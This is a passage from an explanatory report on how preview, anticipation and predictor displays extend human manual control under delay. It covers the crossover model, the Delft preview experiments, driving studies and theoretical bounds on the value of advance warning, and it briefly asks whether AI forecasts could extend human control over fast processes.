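# Preview, anticipation and predictor displays: how foresight extends what people can control, and whether AI forecasts can do the same

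## What limits how fast a person can control something?

In manual control, a person steers a machine or process by watching what it does and continually correcting it, as a driver does to hold a lane or an operator does to move a robot arm in another building. If the machine or process changes too fast, the corrections come too late to help. The limit depends partly on the machine and partly on the person, who needs time to see, decide and move.

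Two aids raise the limit. Preview lets a person see the path they will have to follow some seconds before they get there, as when a driver sees a bend in the road ahead. A predictor display shows where the machine is heading, which a model computes from the machine's state and the operator's commands. With either one, people can control faster or more delayed systems than they can by reacting to errors after they occur. A newer question is whether forecasts from artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly help people in charge of very fast processes, where delay is also the underlying problem.

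The theory grew out of gunnery. During the Second World War Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, measured how gunners corrected the aim of a power-driven gun. He hoped to find a roughly linear law relating their movements to the aiming error, so that the mathematics of automatic control could also describe people. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a survey for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, could draw on three decades of such measurements, many of them made with pilots.

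### The control loop

When a driver follows a winding road, the road sets a goal, the heading the car should have. Engineers call the car's actual heading the output. The driver sees the difference between the two, called the error, and turns the wheel. The car (in general, the controlled element) changes heading, and the driver sees a new error. This is a closed loop, because each action changes what the person sees next.

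Controlled elements differ in how they respond to the operator's input. An accelerator pedal roughly sets a car's speed. A steering wheel at moderate speed sets how quickly the heading changes. The stick of a spacecraft with its dampers off sets an acceleration, so the craft keeps turning after the pilot lets go. Before the war, two aeronautical researchers, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, thought a mathematical treatment of piloted flight was nearly impossible because the pilot would change methods with every machine.

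Pilots do change methods, and the change turned out to be the regularity. McRuer and Krendel had a professional instructor pilot track a random-looking signal on a screen with a stiff little stick, while an analogue computer stood in for one machine after another. When the stick set a rate of change, the pilot's movements were close to a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. When it set an acceleration, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and did so 0.43 seconds late. The person supplied whatever the machine lacked, so that the two together behaved in nearly the same way each time:

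rate of change of the output = ω × (the error d seconds ago)

In the crossover model, a person and the machine they control act together like an integrator with a delay, meaning that their combined output moves at a rate proportional to their input after a total delay d. The crossover frequency, ω, measures how hard the person corrects. The model describes the combined system well near that frequency but poorly far from it.

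### Why delay sets a ceiling

The person's share of d is the effective delay. *A review of human sensory dynamics* (Nash, Cole and Bigler, 2016) describes the stages that contribute to it, each of which takes time. Receptors in the eye, inner ear and muscles turn a stimulus into nerve signals, the brain combines these and plans a response, and motor neurons signal muscle fibres to contract. Muscle also builds up force gradually, and engineers count this lag as part of the delay. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) therefore defines effective delay to include both transport delays and fast neuromuscular lags.

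Correcting harder to make up for the delay eventually makes errors grow. This can be seen with an error that swings back and forth at a steady frequency. An integrator's output lags its input by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. The delay d adds a further lag equal to the frequency times d, so it takes up more of a cycle when the swing is faster. If the two lags add up to half a cycle, the output comes back as new error in step with the old, because the loop subtracts the output from the goal. At the crossover frequency, the error also comes back at full size, so the swing sustains itself, and any harder correction makes it grow.

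A stable loop therefore has to keep its total lag at crossover below half a cycle. The amount in hand is the phase margin:

phase margin = π − (π/2 + ωd) = π/2 − ωd

If the person wants a phase margin of 30 degrees (π/6 radians), ωd can be at most π/3, so the crossover frequency ω can be at most 1.05/d. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, that limit is 3.5 radians per second, or one full swing about every 1.8 seconds. If a remote link adds another second, making d 1.3 seconds, the limit drops to 0.8 radians per second, or one swing in nearly eight seconds. Giving up the margin would raise these limits only to 5.2 and 1.2 radians per second, and at those frequencies the loop would oscillate indefinitely.

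The 30-degree margin is an assumption, but a plausible one. McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second with a delay of 0.18 seconds when the stick set a rate, and 3.25 radians per second with a delay of 0.33 seconds when it set an acceleration. The formula gives margins of about 41 and 29 degrees for these two cases.

The crossover frequency is a lower bound on the bandwidth, the highest frequency of change that person and machine can together follow accurately. McRuer and Krendel give a rule of thumb for the error. If the goal's movements are spread evenly over frequencies up to some limit, the mean squared error, as a fraction of the goal's mean squared movement, is about a third of (limit/ω)², where ω is the crossover frequency. For a goal that moves at up to 1 radian per second, the operator with the 0.3-second delay has a typical error around a sixth of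 the goal's typical movement. The rule doesn't hold for the operator with the 1.3-second delay, but when I work through the same loop exactly, I get a larger error than if this person had let go of the stick. Pilots seem to sense something like this, since they correct less once the goal's bandwidth nears about 0.8 of the crossover frequency.

McRuer and Krendel describe a test that shows the limit on how fast a person can control something. The person tries to steady an unstable element, much like balancing a broom on a palm, while the experimenter makes it move away faster and faster until the person loses control. The point of failure depends almost entirely on the effective delay, so it serves as a measure of that delay. Laboratories have used the test to study the effects of heat, noise, alcohol, fatigue and enforced bed rest.

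Delay limits control most in remote operation. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* separates two problems: the output lags behind the command, and the control loop becomes unstable at high bandwidth. A predictive display helps with the lag. To address the instability, the paper proposes slowing the operator down with a hand controller that resists quick movements.

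### What the calculation leaves out

The 0.3-second figure represents a delay that varies. The instructor pilot's delay fell to about 0.07 seconds on a mildly unstable machine that needed constant attention. Training shortens the delay, and so does the muscle tension that comes with a busier task. McRuer and Krendel's numbers also come from practised, motivated people who were doing nothing else, so an ordinary operator in everyday conditions will probably do worse. In *Visuoinertial and visual feedback in online steering control*, drivers kept a disturbed vehicle on the road better, and with less lag at high frequencies, when they could feel the motion as well as see it.

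People also don't necessarily correct all the time. *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path* models steering as a series of separate ballistic movements, which aren't adjusted once they start. It finds response times below the commonly used 0.20 seconds, partly because it measures only up to the start of the hand movement. The crossover model doesn't represent these separate movements. It also sets aside the remnant, the part of the operator's movement that has no consistent relation to the error. According to Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Perspective on Compensatory, Pursuit and Preview Manual Control*, some of this apparent noise comes from the operator's strategy, which averaging over a whole run hides.

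*Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* (2021) also notes that the model explains little about why people behave this way, except that it is sound engineering, and that operators trade performance against mental effort. All this makes the exact numbers uncertain, but the inverse relation between delay and crossover frequency still holds for any controller, human or not, that waits for an error before it acts.

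### Feedback, feedforward and three displays

Feedback is acting on an error that one has already observed, as when a driver drifts towards the verge and turns the wheel. Feedforward is acting in advance on knowledge of what is coming, as when a driver sees a bend and turns the wheel. Feedforward goes directly from the goal to the hands, outside the feedback loop, so a late response makes the car turn late but cannot start the self-reinforcing oscillation described above. If the knowledge arrives early enough, feedforward can cancel the delay entirely.

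When the goal is a regular wave, people pick up the rhythm and reproduce it with almost no lag. One operator in McRuer and Krendel's survey kept producing much the same wave, though somewhat out of step, after the target, the output and the error had all disappeared from the screen. By following the rhythm, people can keep up with waves of nearly two cycles per second, or about 12 radians per second, several times the ceiling in the worked example. At that speed they have to stop correcting continuously, and they begin to make errors in timing and size. This kind of mental prediction, with or without a display, is called anticipation.

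What a person can anticipate depends partly on what they can see, and researchers distinguish three kinds of display. A compensatory display shows only the error, usually as a mark that the operator tries to hold on a fixed line. The operator cannot tell whether the mark moved because the goal changed or because a gust hit the aircraft. McRuer and Krendel compare this to a motorist hugging the guideline in dense fog.

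A pursuit display shows the target and the output as separate moving marks, so the operator can respond to the target itself and judge from its speed where it will be a fraction of a second later. In the comparisons that McRuer and Krendel collected, the pursuit display was clearly better than a compensatory display when the stick set the output's position and the target moved at moderate frequencies. When the stick set the output's rate of change, the two displays differed little.

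A preview display also shows where the target will go. In *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues, 2023), a red line marks the target, and the person moves a green circle with a steering wheel. Above the line, a white curve scrolls down the screen, showing where the line will go over the next second or so. People generally track better with a preview curve than without one.

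Most of the theory covers the compensatory display, because it is the easiest to analyse. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) complain in *Manual Control Cybernetics* that their field can therefore model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". They find it hard to think of realistic tasks that are closer to pure compensatory tracking than to pursuit or preview. The worked example is therefore best read as a limit on people who cannot see what is coming.

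Drivers who can see ahead still need feedback, because a preview doesn't show gusts, bumps or their own mistakes. Nash and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers had to change lanes without visual feedback. Some drivers made the first turn of the wheel but then failed to steer back.

### Three kinds of foresight

McRuer and Krendel work out that ideal feedforward would require the operator to invert the controlled element's behaviour, choosing now the movement that will produce the wanted output later. To do this, the operator needs to know where the goal is going and how the machine will respond.

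These are different kinds of foresight, and a person can have one without the other. A driver in an unfamiliar van can see a bend ahead and still misjudge how the van will handle it. Preview lets people see the input they have to follow. They learn to foresee how their own system will respond through practice or, when the response is slow or the signal is late, with the help of a predictor display.

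A further kind of foresight concerns what an act will cause beyond the machine. McRuer and Krendel come close to describing it when they discuss overtaking. A skilled driver pulls out and passes in one prepared sequence, which works as long as everything else on the road behaves as the driver assumed. If the other car speeds up or drifts across, they write, "deep trouble could result". A curve on a screen can't simply display this future in advance, because the other driver may react to the manoeuvre itself. People need the same kind of foresight when they control a market operation or a fleet of software agents by approving or vetoing actions.

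A person can hold formal authority over a process too fast to follow while its outcomes no longer depend on their judgment. This report calls this nominal control. An AI system that forecast the consequences of each available action might restore that person's real influence, much as seeing the road ahead lets a driver go faster. But a driver can check the preview against the road within seconds, and the preview doesn't include a recommended speed. Someone who receives a forecast about a process they can't follow may have no way to check it, and may end up doing whatever it favours. Could such forecasts extend what people control, as preview and predictor displays do, or would they come to determine the decisions?

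## How does seeing the path ahead change what a person can track?

People can anticipate a path they cannot see if they know its pattern, as operators do when they track a regular wave. In 1960 Krendel and McRuer proposed a scheme for such skills, which Mulder and colleagues summarise as three stages. At the compensatory stage, people correct errors once they see them. At the pursuit or preview stage, they also respond to the target's movement, including any part of its future path they can see. At the precognitive stage, they know what the target will do and can make a prepared movement without waiting for feedback.

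How well a person can track a target depends on the display, the controlled element and the target itself. An irregular target has little pattern to learn, but even a pursuit display without preview offers a few clues. Mulder and colleagues give the example of a target near the edge of its range, which will have to turn back soon, so a person might keep their own mark slightly to the inside of it. A driver on an unfamiliar winding road lacks even that clue and has to see the bends.

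### The difficulty of modelling preview

Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer, proposed three theoretical models of preview control in 1966. Van der El (2018), in *How humans use preview information in manual control*, groups them with the many later models that combine feedforward from the path with feedback on the error. He also explains why researchers struggled to test such models against human behavior.

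With a preview display, a person can respond to the path, the output and the error between them. Because the error is the path minus the output, moving the stick by twice the error is the same as moving it by twice the path minus twice the output. Researchers therefore can't tell these two strategies apart from any record of hand movements. They can separate at most two of the three responses, and only with a second signal, such as a simulated gust, that moves the output independently of the path.

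A. van Lunteren, at Delft University of Technology, made the first such measurements with preview in 1979. By then, researchers were turning to optimal control models, which assume that people control about as well as their limits allow. Over five decades they proposed dozens of preview and steering models, which used the road's sideways position, its curvature or the angle at which the driver sees it, at one, two or many points ahead. Several could reproduce a person's steering well, but according to van der El, nobody had measured whether any of them used the preview the way a person does.

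Van der El's group at Delft built the path from one set of sine waves and the disturbance from another, with no frequency in common. This let them attribute hand movements at the path's frequencies to the path and those at the disturbance's frequencies to the disturbance, and measure the size and timing of each response. They then built a model to fit these measurements.

### Two viewpoints on the path

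In the Delft model, a person uses two points on the visible path. The far viewpoint usually lies 0.6 to 1.2 seconds ahead and the near viewpoint 0.1 to 0.6 seconds ahead. The person steers as if the machine should already be where the path will be at the far viewpoint, much as a driver points the car at a spot up the road and not at the tarmac under the bumper. The model has two steps:

internal error = far gain × (smoothed path at the far viewpoint) − (output now)

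stick movement = error gain × (internal error + lead time × its rate of change) + near gain × (rate of change of the path at the near viewpoint)

The hand carries out this movement after a delay, and the muscles smooth it. *Effects of Preview on Human Control Behavior in Tracking Tasks* (Van der El, Pool and colleagues, 2018) gives the following values for one participant who could see one second of the path ahead.

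| Term | What it describes | Stick sets a rate | Stick sets an acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far look-ahead time | How far ahead the person aims | 0.70 s | 0.99 s |
| Smoothing time | How long a stretch of path the person averages | 0.38 s | 0.59 s |
| Far gain | How much of the path's movement the person tries to follow | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Error gain | How hard the person corrects | 1.11 | 0.14 |
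| Lead time | How much the person responds to the speed of the error | none | 2.22 s |
| Near look-ahead time | Where the person picks up fast wiggles | 0.34 s | no clear response |
| Near gain | How strongly the person responds to them | 0.18 | no clear response |
| Response delay | Time to see, decide and start moving | 0.18 s | 0.31 s |
| Neuromuscular frequency | Roughly the fastest movement the arm and stick pass on in full | 10.2 rad/s | 5.3 rad/s |

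The model also includes a damping ratio for the arm and stick, which together behave like a mass on a spring. The error gain, lead time, delay and muscle terms all come from the older theory of compensatory tracking. Preview adds the far and near viewpoints.

A far gain of 1 means the person tries to follow the path fully, and a gain of 0 means they ignore it and only steady the machine. The participant in the table tried to follow only about 60 per cent of the path's movement when the stick set an acceleration. A machine controlled this way drifts unless the person keeps correcting it, which leaves less attention for the path.

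### Why aiming ahead removes the lag

A simplified version of the model shows what the far viewpoint does. Suppose that the stick sets a rate, that the far gain is 1, and that the person neither smooths the path nor uses the near viewpoint. The crossover model then becomes:

rate of change of the output = ω × (path L seconds ahead − output), both as they stood d seconds ago

Here ω is the crossover frequency, L the look-ahead time and d the delay. Suppose the path moves sideways at a steady speed v and the output is exactly on it. The path L seconds ahead is then v × L away from the output, so the output moves at ω × v × L. To stay on the path it has to move at v, which requires L = 1/ω. A person who doesn't look ahead ends up trailing the path by 1/ω seconds.

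The delay drops out of this result because the person sees the path and the output equally late. But it still limits how large ω can be. Someone who reacts slowly has to correct more gently, and so trails further behind and needs to look further ahead.

In the Delft rate task, each unit of stick movement produced 1.5 units of speed. With the error gain of 1.11 from the table, ω is about 1.7 radians per second and the best look-ahead time is about 0.6 seconds. If the path sways at 1 radian per second and the delay is 0.26 seconds, the simplified equation gives an error of about 58 per cent of the sway without look-ahead and about 2 per cent with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Real people do much worse than 2 per cent because their movements are irregular and gusts disturb the machine, but the calculation shows how much of the error comes from responding late.

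Removing this lateness takes no extra effort, because aiming ahead makes the person move the stick earlier but no further. When van der El and colleagues simulated the full model and moved only the far viewpoint, the error fell substantially while the amount of stick movement stayed the same.

A fixed head start works for slow movements of the path but not for fast ones, where a shift of 0.6 seconds can put the response badly out of step. People therefore smooth the path before they follow it, averaging over the stretch that leads up to the far viewpoint. This average lies nearer than the viewpoint itself, which shortens the head start, so people place the viewpoint further out to compensate. Smoothing also makes them cut corners, because the smoothed path runs inside each sharp turn.

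People use the near viewpoint to follow the fast wiggles that smoothing removes. When the stick sets the machine's rate of movement, the ideal stick movement for a fast wiggle is proportional to the path's rate of change, and the near response has this form. The response is feedforward in the strict sense, because the person inverts the machine's behaviour and makes the movement without checking the result. In the simulations, a stronger near response reduced error only slightly further and required much more stick movement. Measured near gains were lower than the values that would have minimized error, so people apparently didn't think the extra accuracy was worth the effort.

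### What preview leaves unchanged

To test these simulations, van der El and colleagues had twelve people follow a path on a screen with either no preview or one second of it. The stick controlled the output's position, velocity or acceleration, while a disturbance also moved the output.

Preview reduced the error with all three kinds of machine, while total stick activity did not change significantly. Errors were larger when the stick set an acceleration than when it set a position, but preview narrowed the difference. The far viewpoint was further ahead for more sluggish machines. With acceleration control it was about one second ahead, at the end of the visible path, which suggests that these participants could have used more preview.

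People corrected the disturbance no better with preview than without it, because the path doesn't show gusts. The contrast between path and disturbance is especially clear in one participant's data. Without preview, tracking the path in one band of frequencies produced a larger error than ignoring it would have. Preview removed that band for movements of the path but not for the disturbance. Advance warning therefore makes up for a person's delay only in responding to the events it covers.

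An older experiment also suggests that preview mostly improves timing. In 1975 K. Ito and M. Ito had two participants follow a path using acceleration control, and measured how closely the output matched the path at each frequency. With preview, the output was much more closely in step with the path, but the match in the size of the movements did not clearly improve.

### How much preview is enough?

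A driver in fog can see only a short stretch of road. The preview time is how long the driver would take to reach the furthest visible point at the current speed. In *Effects of Preview Time in Manual Tracking Tasks*, Van der El, Padmos and colleagues (2018) investigated, first by calculation and then by experiment, how much preview time people need before more stops helping.

For the calculation, they varied the preview time in the two-viewpoint model from 0 to 2 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds. At each step, a computer searched for the gains, smoothing and far viewpoint that gave the smallest error, while keeping the viewpoints within the visible path and the loop's phase margin at 20 degrees or more. They fixed the response delay at 0.26 seconds for the rate task and 0.3 seconds for the acceleration task, and left out the irregular part of human control.

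The calculated error fell as the preview time grew, until it levelled off at a critical preview time of about 0.6 seconds when the stick set a rate and about 1.15 seconds when it set an acceleration. When the preview was shorter than the critical time, the best place for the far viewpoint was always the last visible point.

Eight men aged 23 to 54, some of them novices, sat in a fixed simulator and used a side-stick to track a path with both kinds of machine at eight preview times: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2 seconds. The path was a sum of twenty sine waves, with most of its movement below 1.5 radians per second. The experimenters used five versions of it so that nobody could memorize it, and added a disturbance as before. Each participant saw his error after every two-minute run. He repeated each condition at least eight times, until his results had settled, and only the last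 five runs counted. Testing with each kind of machine took about four hours.

The measured error fell with preview time much as the calculated error did. Participants got most of the benefit from the first 0.5 to 0.75 seconds of preview with rate control, and from the first 1 to 1.66 seconds with acceleration control. Van der El and colleagues conclude that the experiment confirms both predictions. The predicted times fall within these ranges, but the ranges are wide. The experiment had no condition between 0.5 and 0.75 seconds, so it could not distinguish a critical time of 0.6 seconds from one of 0.7.

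The size of the errors is a stricter test of the calculation than the point where they levelled off. With rate control, the parts of the error that came from the path and from the disturbance matched the calculation almost perfectly. With acceleration control, people consistently made larger errors than calculated. They were more irregular, probably because the machine had no damping, and most followed the path less fully than would have been best. The fitted model accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in stick movement with rate control and over 75 per cent with acceleration control.

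The participants also used the path much as the calculation had suggested they should. They kept the far viewpoint at the end of the visible path while the path was short, and stopped moving it outwards once the path was long enough. Some still aimed at the end when the path extended only a little past the critical time, perhaps because the end of a line draws attention. With 2 seconds of path, every participant had settled close to the calculated point except one in the acceleration task.

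Preview also changed how people responded to errors. As the preview time grew, the delay in the rate task fell from about 0.3 to 0.2 seconds. In the acceleration task, the error gain rose from 0.15 to 0.28 and the lead time fell from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds, so people corrected errors more strongly and relied less on judging how fast the error was changing.

The benefit levels off because there is little error left for more preview to reduce. Once participants could see more than 0.5 seconds of path with rate control, or 0.75 seconds with acceleration control, they responded to the path with nearly ideal timing at frequencies up to about 4 radians per second, which covered almost all of its movement. The remaining error came largely from the disturbance and from people's own irregularity.

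Too much preview might make tracking slightly worse. With acceleration control, errors rose a little when preview time increased from 1.66 to 2 seconds. Van der El and colleagues found no change in behaviour that would explain the rise, and suggest that the extra path may have distracted people or led them to try less hard. The study had eight participants, so the rise may also be due to chance.

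Participants began to use the near viewpoint only when they could see more than about 0.5 seconds of the path ahead in the rate task and 0.75 seconds in the acceleration task. The fastest wave in the path took 0.54 seconds to complete a cycle. Van der El and colleagues infer that people were recognising a whole wave and reproducing it, rather than responding to a single point. If so, the near response is a small-scale version of the precognitive skill people use to follow a regular wave from memory.

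### Earlier measurements

Van der El and colleagues also compared their calculation with experiments from the 1970s, none of which included a disturbance. L. D. Reid and N. H. Drewell tested six people with rate control. M. Tomizuka and D. E. Whitney tested three people with rate and acceleration control, and Ito and Ito tested two people with the same controls. In the first two experiments, errors levelled off at about the calculated times. Ito and Ito found somewhat shorter times, possibly because their path contained faster movements, up to 2.5 radians per second compared with 1.5 in Tomizuka and Whitney's experiment.

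Van der El puts Ito and Ito's figures at about 0.5 seconds for rate control and about 1 second for both acceleration and position control. The position-control figure is odd, because people in the twelve-person experiment looked less far ahead with position control than with rate or acceleration control. Ito and Ito had two participants, which is too few to resolve the discrepancy.

In the tracking and driving studies that van der El and colleagues cite, critical preview times range from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. They warn against treating any of these figures as a constant of human performance, because the critical time depends on the person as well as the machine. Someone who corrects harder brings the output onto the path sooner and so needs less preview, as L = 1/ω implies. Practice, motivation and even display size could therefore change the critical time.

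### Do people look at the points they steer by?

The two viewpoints come from fitting a model to hand movements, and another model might fit the same movements differently. Rezunenko, van der El and colleagues (2018), in *Relating Human Gaze and Manual Control Behavior in Preview Tracking Tasks*, recorded where people looked and hid parts of the path to get independent evidence.

Eight people used a rate-control stick to track a path scrolling from right to left across a screen. They saw the next 1.5 seconds of the path in one condition and had no preview in another. In the other two conditions, the experimenters hid either the stretch from 0 to 0.5 seconds ahead, where the near viewpoint should lie, or the stretch from 0.35 to 0.85 seconds ahead, where the far viewpoint should lie.

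The eye sees sharply over only about one degree, which on this screen covered 0.22 seconds of path. With the full path visible, the fitted viewpoints lay about 0.25 and 0.8 seconds ahead. Together with the output mark, they spanned about four degrees, so participants could not see all three sharply at once. Participants typically kept their gaze about 0.15 seconds ahead rather than glancing back and forth, and they seldom looked at the far viewpoint. Their eyes moved up and down with their own output mark, which was the only thing on the screen that showed the disturbance.

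The far viewpoint contributes the most in the model, so people must have seen that part of the path mainly through peripheral vision. Gaze is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the path a person is using. Judged by their eye movements alone, these people would have seemed to hardly look ahead.

People tracked worse when either stretch was hidden than when they could see the full path. When the near stretch was missing, most still looked into the gap, and the fitted viewpoints mostly stayed inside whichever stretch was hidden instead of moving to the visible path. Rezunenko and colleagues think that people kept aiming at the best point and estimated its position from the path beyond the gap.

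A more cautious reading of this result is that a viewpoint in a blank part of the screen summarizes when a person responds, rather than marking a spot they attend to. A look-ahead time measures how early the person responds, and many combinations of points on the path could produce the same timing. The study was also small, and the eye tracker drifted as participants shifted in their seats.

### From the screen to the road

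In an experiment published in 1995, Michael Land and Julia Horwood had drivers steer along a winding road in a simulator that showed only horizontal strips of it, each one degree high. At 16.9 metres per second, or about 60 kilometres per hour, drivers needed two well-chosen strips, one near and one far, to steer as well as they did with the whole road visible. At 12.5 metres per second, a single strip was enough.

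Van der El's driving experiments point to a simpler explanation of this than the one many researchers adopted, that drivers use two separate regions of the road. He started with the plain tracking task and added the features of driving step by step: perspective, physical motion, a view that turns with the car, and finally a lane with some width. Drivers still responded to the far viewpoint after each step, but evidence that they responded to the near one became scarcer as the task became more realistic.

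In one of these experiments, eight drivers followed a winding road at 50 kilometres per hour against simulated gusts. Their steering fitted a model in which the driver turns the wheel in proportion to the angle between the car's direction and a single point on the road 0.5 to 0.75 seconds ahead, or about 7 to 10 metres. A driver can see this angle directly through the windscreen without working out the car's position in the lane.

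Van der El estimated each driver's look-ahead time in two ways, from how early the driver responded to bends and from how the driver weighed the car's position against its heading. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.998 across the eight drivers. His simulations suggest why drivers adjust this time so precisely. Placing the far viewpoint 0.3 seconds from its best position made the car stray about four times as far from the centre line. With a look-ahead time below about 0.25 seconds, the car and driver became unstable. Aiming too far ahead made steering calmer and more stable but less accurate.

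The single aim point is compatible with Land and Horwood's strips. Van der El argues that at low speed, bends arrive slowly and the driver needs only the aim point. At higher speed, the driver also has to smooth the path and judge how quickly the car is turning, using information from other parts of the scene.

The drivers' look-ahead times on a winding road were close to the critical preview time for rate control on a screen, which is some reason to trust the laboratory results. But these results come from simulators, where practised people tried hard to stay on an exact line at a constant speed. Real drivers may let the car wander and steer only when it nears the edge of the lane. They can also slow down in fog, which gives them more preview time for the same visible distance. Van der El lists real-world measurements of preview control among the remaining tasks.

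The critical preview time also applies to only one part of driving. Van der El distinguishes navigation (choosing a route), guidance (planning a path around a parked van or a pedestrian) and control (keeping to that path). The experiments gave people the path and measured control. Guidance needs a longer view. A driver at 50 kilometres per hour who takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, which is 2 seconds of road at that speed. Steering well requires less than half that preview, so a driver in fog can stay in the lane and still be going too fast to stop for an obstacle in it.

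## How much is foresight worth in theory, and what do errors cost?

A mountain biker can see a bend in the trail before reaching it, but feels most bumps only when the wheel hits them. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021) turned this difference into a formula for how much advance warning can improve control and how much error remains however early the warning comes.

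In their model, the error is the rider's sideways distance from the middle of the trail. Time passes in short steps, and at each one:

next error = error now + disturbance + correction

A disturbance is anything that moves the bike and the trail apart, whether a bump or a bend, and it changes the error by at most 1 unit per step. The correction comes late. Nerves take time to carry signals (the signalling delay), and sensing, deciding and moving the muscles take more (the internal delay). Seeing the trail ahead gives the rider a head start, so what matters is the net delay:

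net delay T = signalling delay + internal delay − advance warning

The rider's corrections are also imprecise. The model represents this by letting only R bits of information per step through the loop, enough to choose among 2^R different corrections. However well the rider steers, the worst error is then at least:

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

The first part, the delay term, is the error that builds up before any correction can take effect. If the disturbance pushes the same way at every step and the rider responds T steps late, the error reaches T units by then.

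The second part, the rate term, arises because the corrections are coarse. Suppose the error lies between −e and e. The next disturbance widens this range to between −(e + 1) and e + 1. With R bits, the rider can divide the range into 2^R equal slices and correct as if the error were in the middle of the slice that contains it, which leaves an error of up to (e + 1)/2^R. The range stops changing when e = (e + 1)/2^R, and solving for e gives the rate term.

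In a loop with a delay of 6 steps and R = 2, the rider has four corrections to choose from. Without warning, the worst error is at least 6 + 1/3, or 6.33. This minimum falls to 2.33 with 4 steps of warning and to 0.33 with 6. A seventh step changes nothing, because the delay term is already zero and warning doesn't affect the rate term. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds, the loop's delay is 0.3 seconds. With disturbances of up to 4 centimetres per second, 6 steps of warning then reduce the minimum from about 1.3 centimetres to less than a millimetre.

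These figures assume the worst possible sequence of pushes. For random pushes, which partly cancel, Nakahira and colleagues derive a similar bound on the mean squared error, max(0, T) + 1/(2^(2R) − 1). The typical error in the example, taken as the square root of this bound, is about 2.5 without warning, 1.4 with 4 steps of warning and 0.26 with 6.

### Spending the warning on accuracy

Warning can reduce the rate term indirectly if the rider uses the extra time to send better information. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick, fast fibres or many thin, slow ones that together carry more information. Nakahira and colleagues approximate this trade-off as R = λ × signalling delay, where R is the information rate and λ represents the space and energy the body uses for the nerve.

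When λ = 0.1, a value used in the paper's illustrations, and the warning only just covers the internal delay, the best nerve takes about 3.8 steps to deliver its signal and the worst error is at least 7.1. If the warning exceeds the internal delay by 20 steps, a slower nerve can use all 20 and carry 2 bits per step, which lowers the bound on the worst error to 0.33. Someone overseeing a machine might likewise use extra lead time to make a slower, more careful judgment, although the formula is only about signals.

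The eyes seem to work this way. The nerve from the inner ear, which lets the eyes compensate for head movements, has about 20,000 fairly thick fibres, and its loop takes about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, and its loop takes about 100 milliseconds. A reader can see the difference by waving a hand in front of a still head, which blurs the hand at one or two cycles per second. If the head shakes while the hand stays still, the hand remains sharp up to about 20 cycles per second.

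On the trail, a fast reflex loop deals with bumps and a slower planning loop deals with bends. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a similar division in aircraft, where slow route planning sits above fast stabilisation. If bumps and bends are independent, and small enough for each loop to handle its own, their errors add. Suppose that bumps are half the size of bends, that the reflex responds 3 steps late, that the rider sees the bends early enough, and that each loop carries 2 bits per step. The bumps then contribute 0.5 × (3 + 1/3), or 1.67, to the error, and the bends contribute 0.33. Five sixths of the error therefore comes from bumps, and seeing further along the trail cannot reduce that part, just as preview did not help the Delft participants against gusts.

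### What the biking experiments tested

Nakahira's group tested these ideas on four people who used a gaming steering wheel to follow a winding trail down a screen. The trail switched between left and right at random moments, so nobody could anticipate a turn without seeing it ahead.

In the first experiment, a motor created the bumps by pushing the wheel for half a second at a time. Participants rode with only bumps, with only bends, and with both. Their error with both had a correlation of 0.57 with the sum of their errors in the separate runs, and the two did not differ significantly. Nakahira and colleagues take this as support for analysing the two loops separately. The support is modest, because a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and a test on four people could easily miss a real difference.

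The second experiment tested lateness and coarseness within one loop. The researchers either delayed the effect of the wheel by up to 0.4 seconds or showed up to 0.8 seconds of the trail ahead. Separately, they limited the wheel to between 1 and 7 bits. A third set of runs combined the two. Each setting lasted 30 seconds, and the researchers discarded data from the first 10 to give participants time to adjust.

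After the researchers allowed for the participants' own error, which is part of both measurements, the error with both handicaps was roughly the error from delay plus the error from coarseness, as in the additive formula. But in the combined runs, more bits of accuracy always came with more delay. By the rule they used, those runs covered only the range from 0.2 seconds of warning to 0.1 seconds of added delay.

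The experiment also couldn't test the size of the predicted errors, because nobody knows the participants' delay and bit rate in this task, and the formula gives only the smallest error an ideal controller could achieve. Participants sat still, and the bumps didn't shake their view as they would on a real trail.

Nakahira and colleagues leave unstable machines, where delay would cause much larger errors, for later work. If an error doubled by itself at every step, six uncorrected pushes of one unit each would add up to 63 units instead of 6.

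### Why longer warning helps less and less

According to the biking formula, warning that exceeds a loop's delay adds no benefit. Yet people in the Delft rate task kept improving with preview well beyond their own delay. One likely reason is that the biking model has no penalty for effort, so its ideal rider can undo any error in a single step. Real people prefer to spread a large correction over time, so they have to start early.

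Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, study a model that does charge for effort. In its simplest version, with a single number for the error:

next error = A × error now + B × correction + disturbance

cost of each step = Q × error² + R × correction²

Here R is the weight on effort, whereas earlier it was a number of bits. The controller knows how the machine behaves, responds without delay, and sees the next k disturbances exactly. The model also covers following a path, because a sideways movement of the path changes the error just as a push would.

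The researchers prove that if the disturbances are random, independent and zero on average, each further step of prediction is worth exponentially less. The scalar case with A, B, Q and R all equal to 1 and disturbances of variance 1 shows how. The theorem needs a number P, the long-run cost of starting with an error of 1, which satisfies P² = P + 1 and is therefore 1.618. The best controller without predictions removes 61.8 per cent of the error at each step and leaves 38.2 per cent, because removing all of it at once would take too much effort. The square of 0.382 is 0.146, and the theorem reduces to:

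average cost = 1.618 − (1 + 0.146 + 0.146² + …), with one term in the brackets for each predicted step

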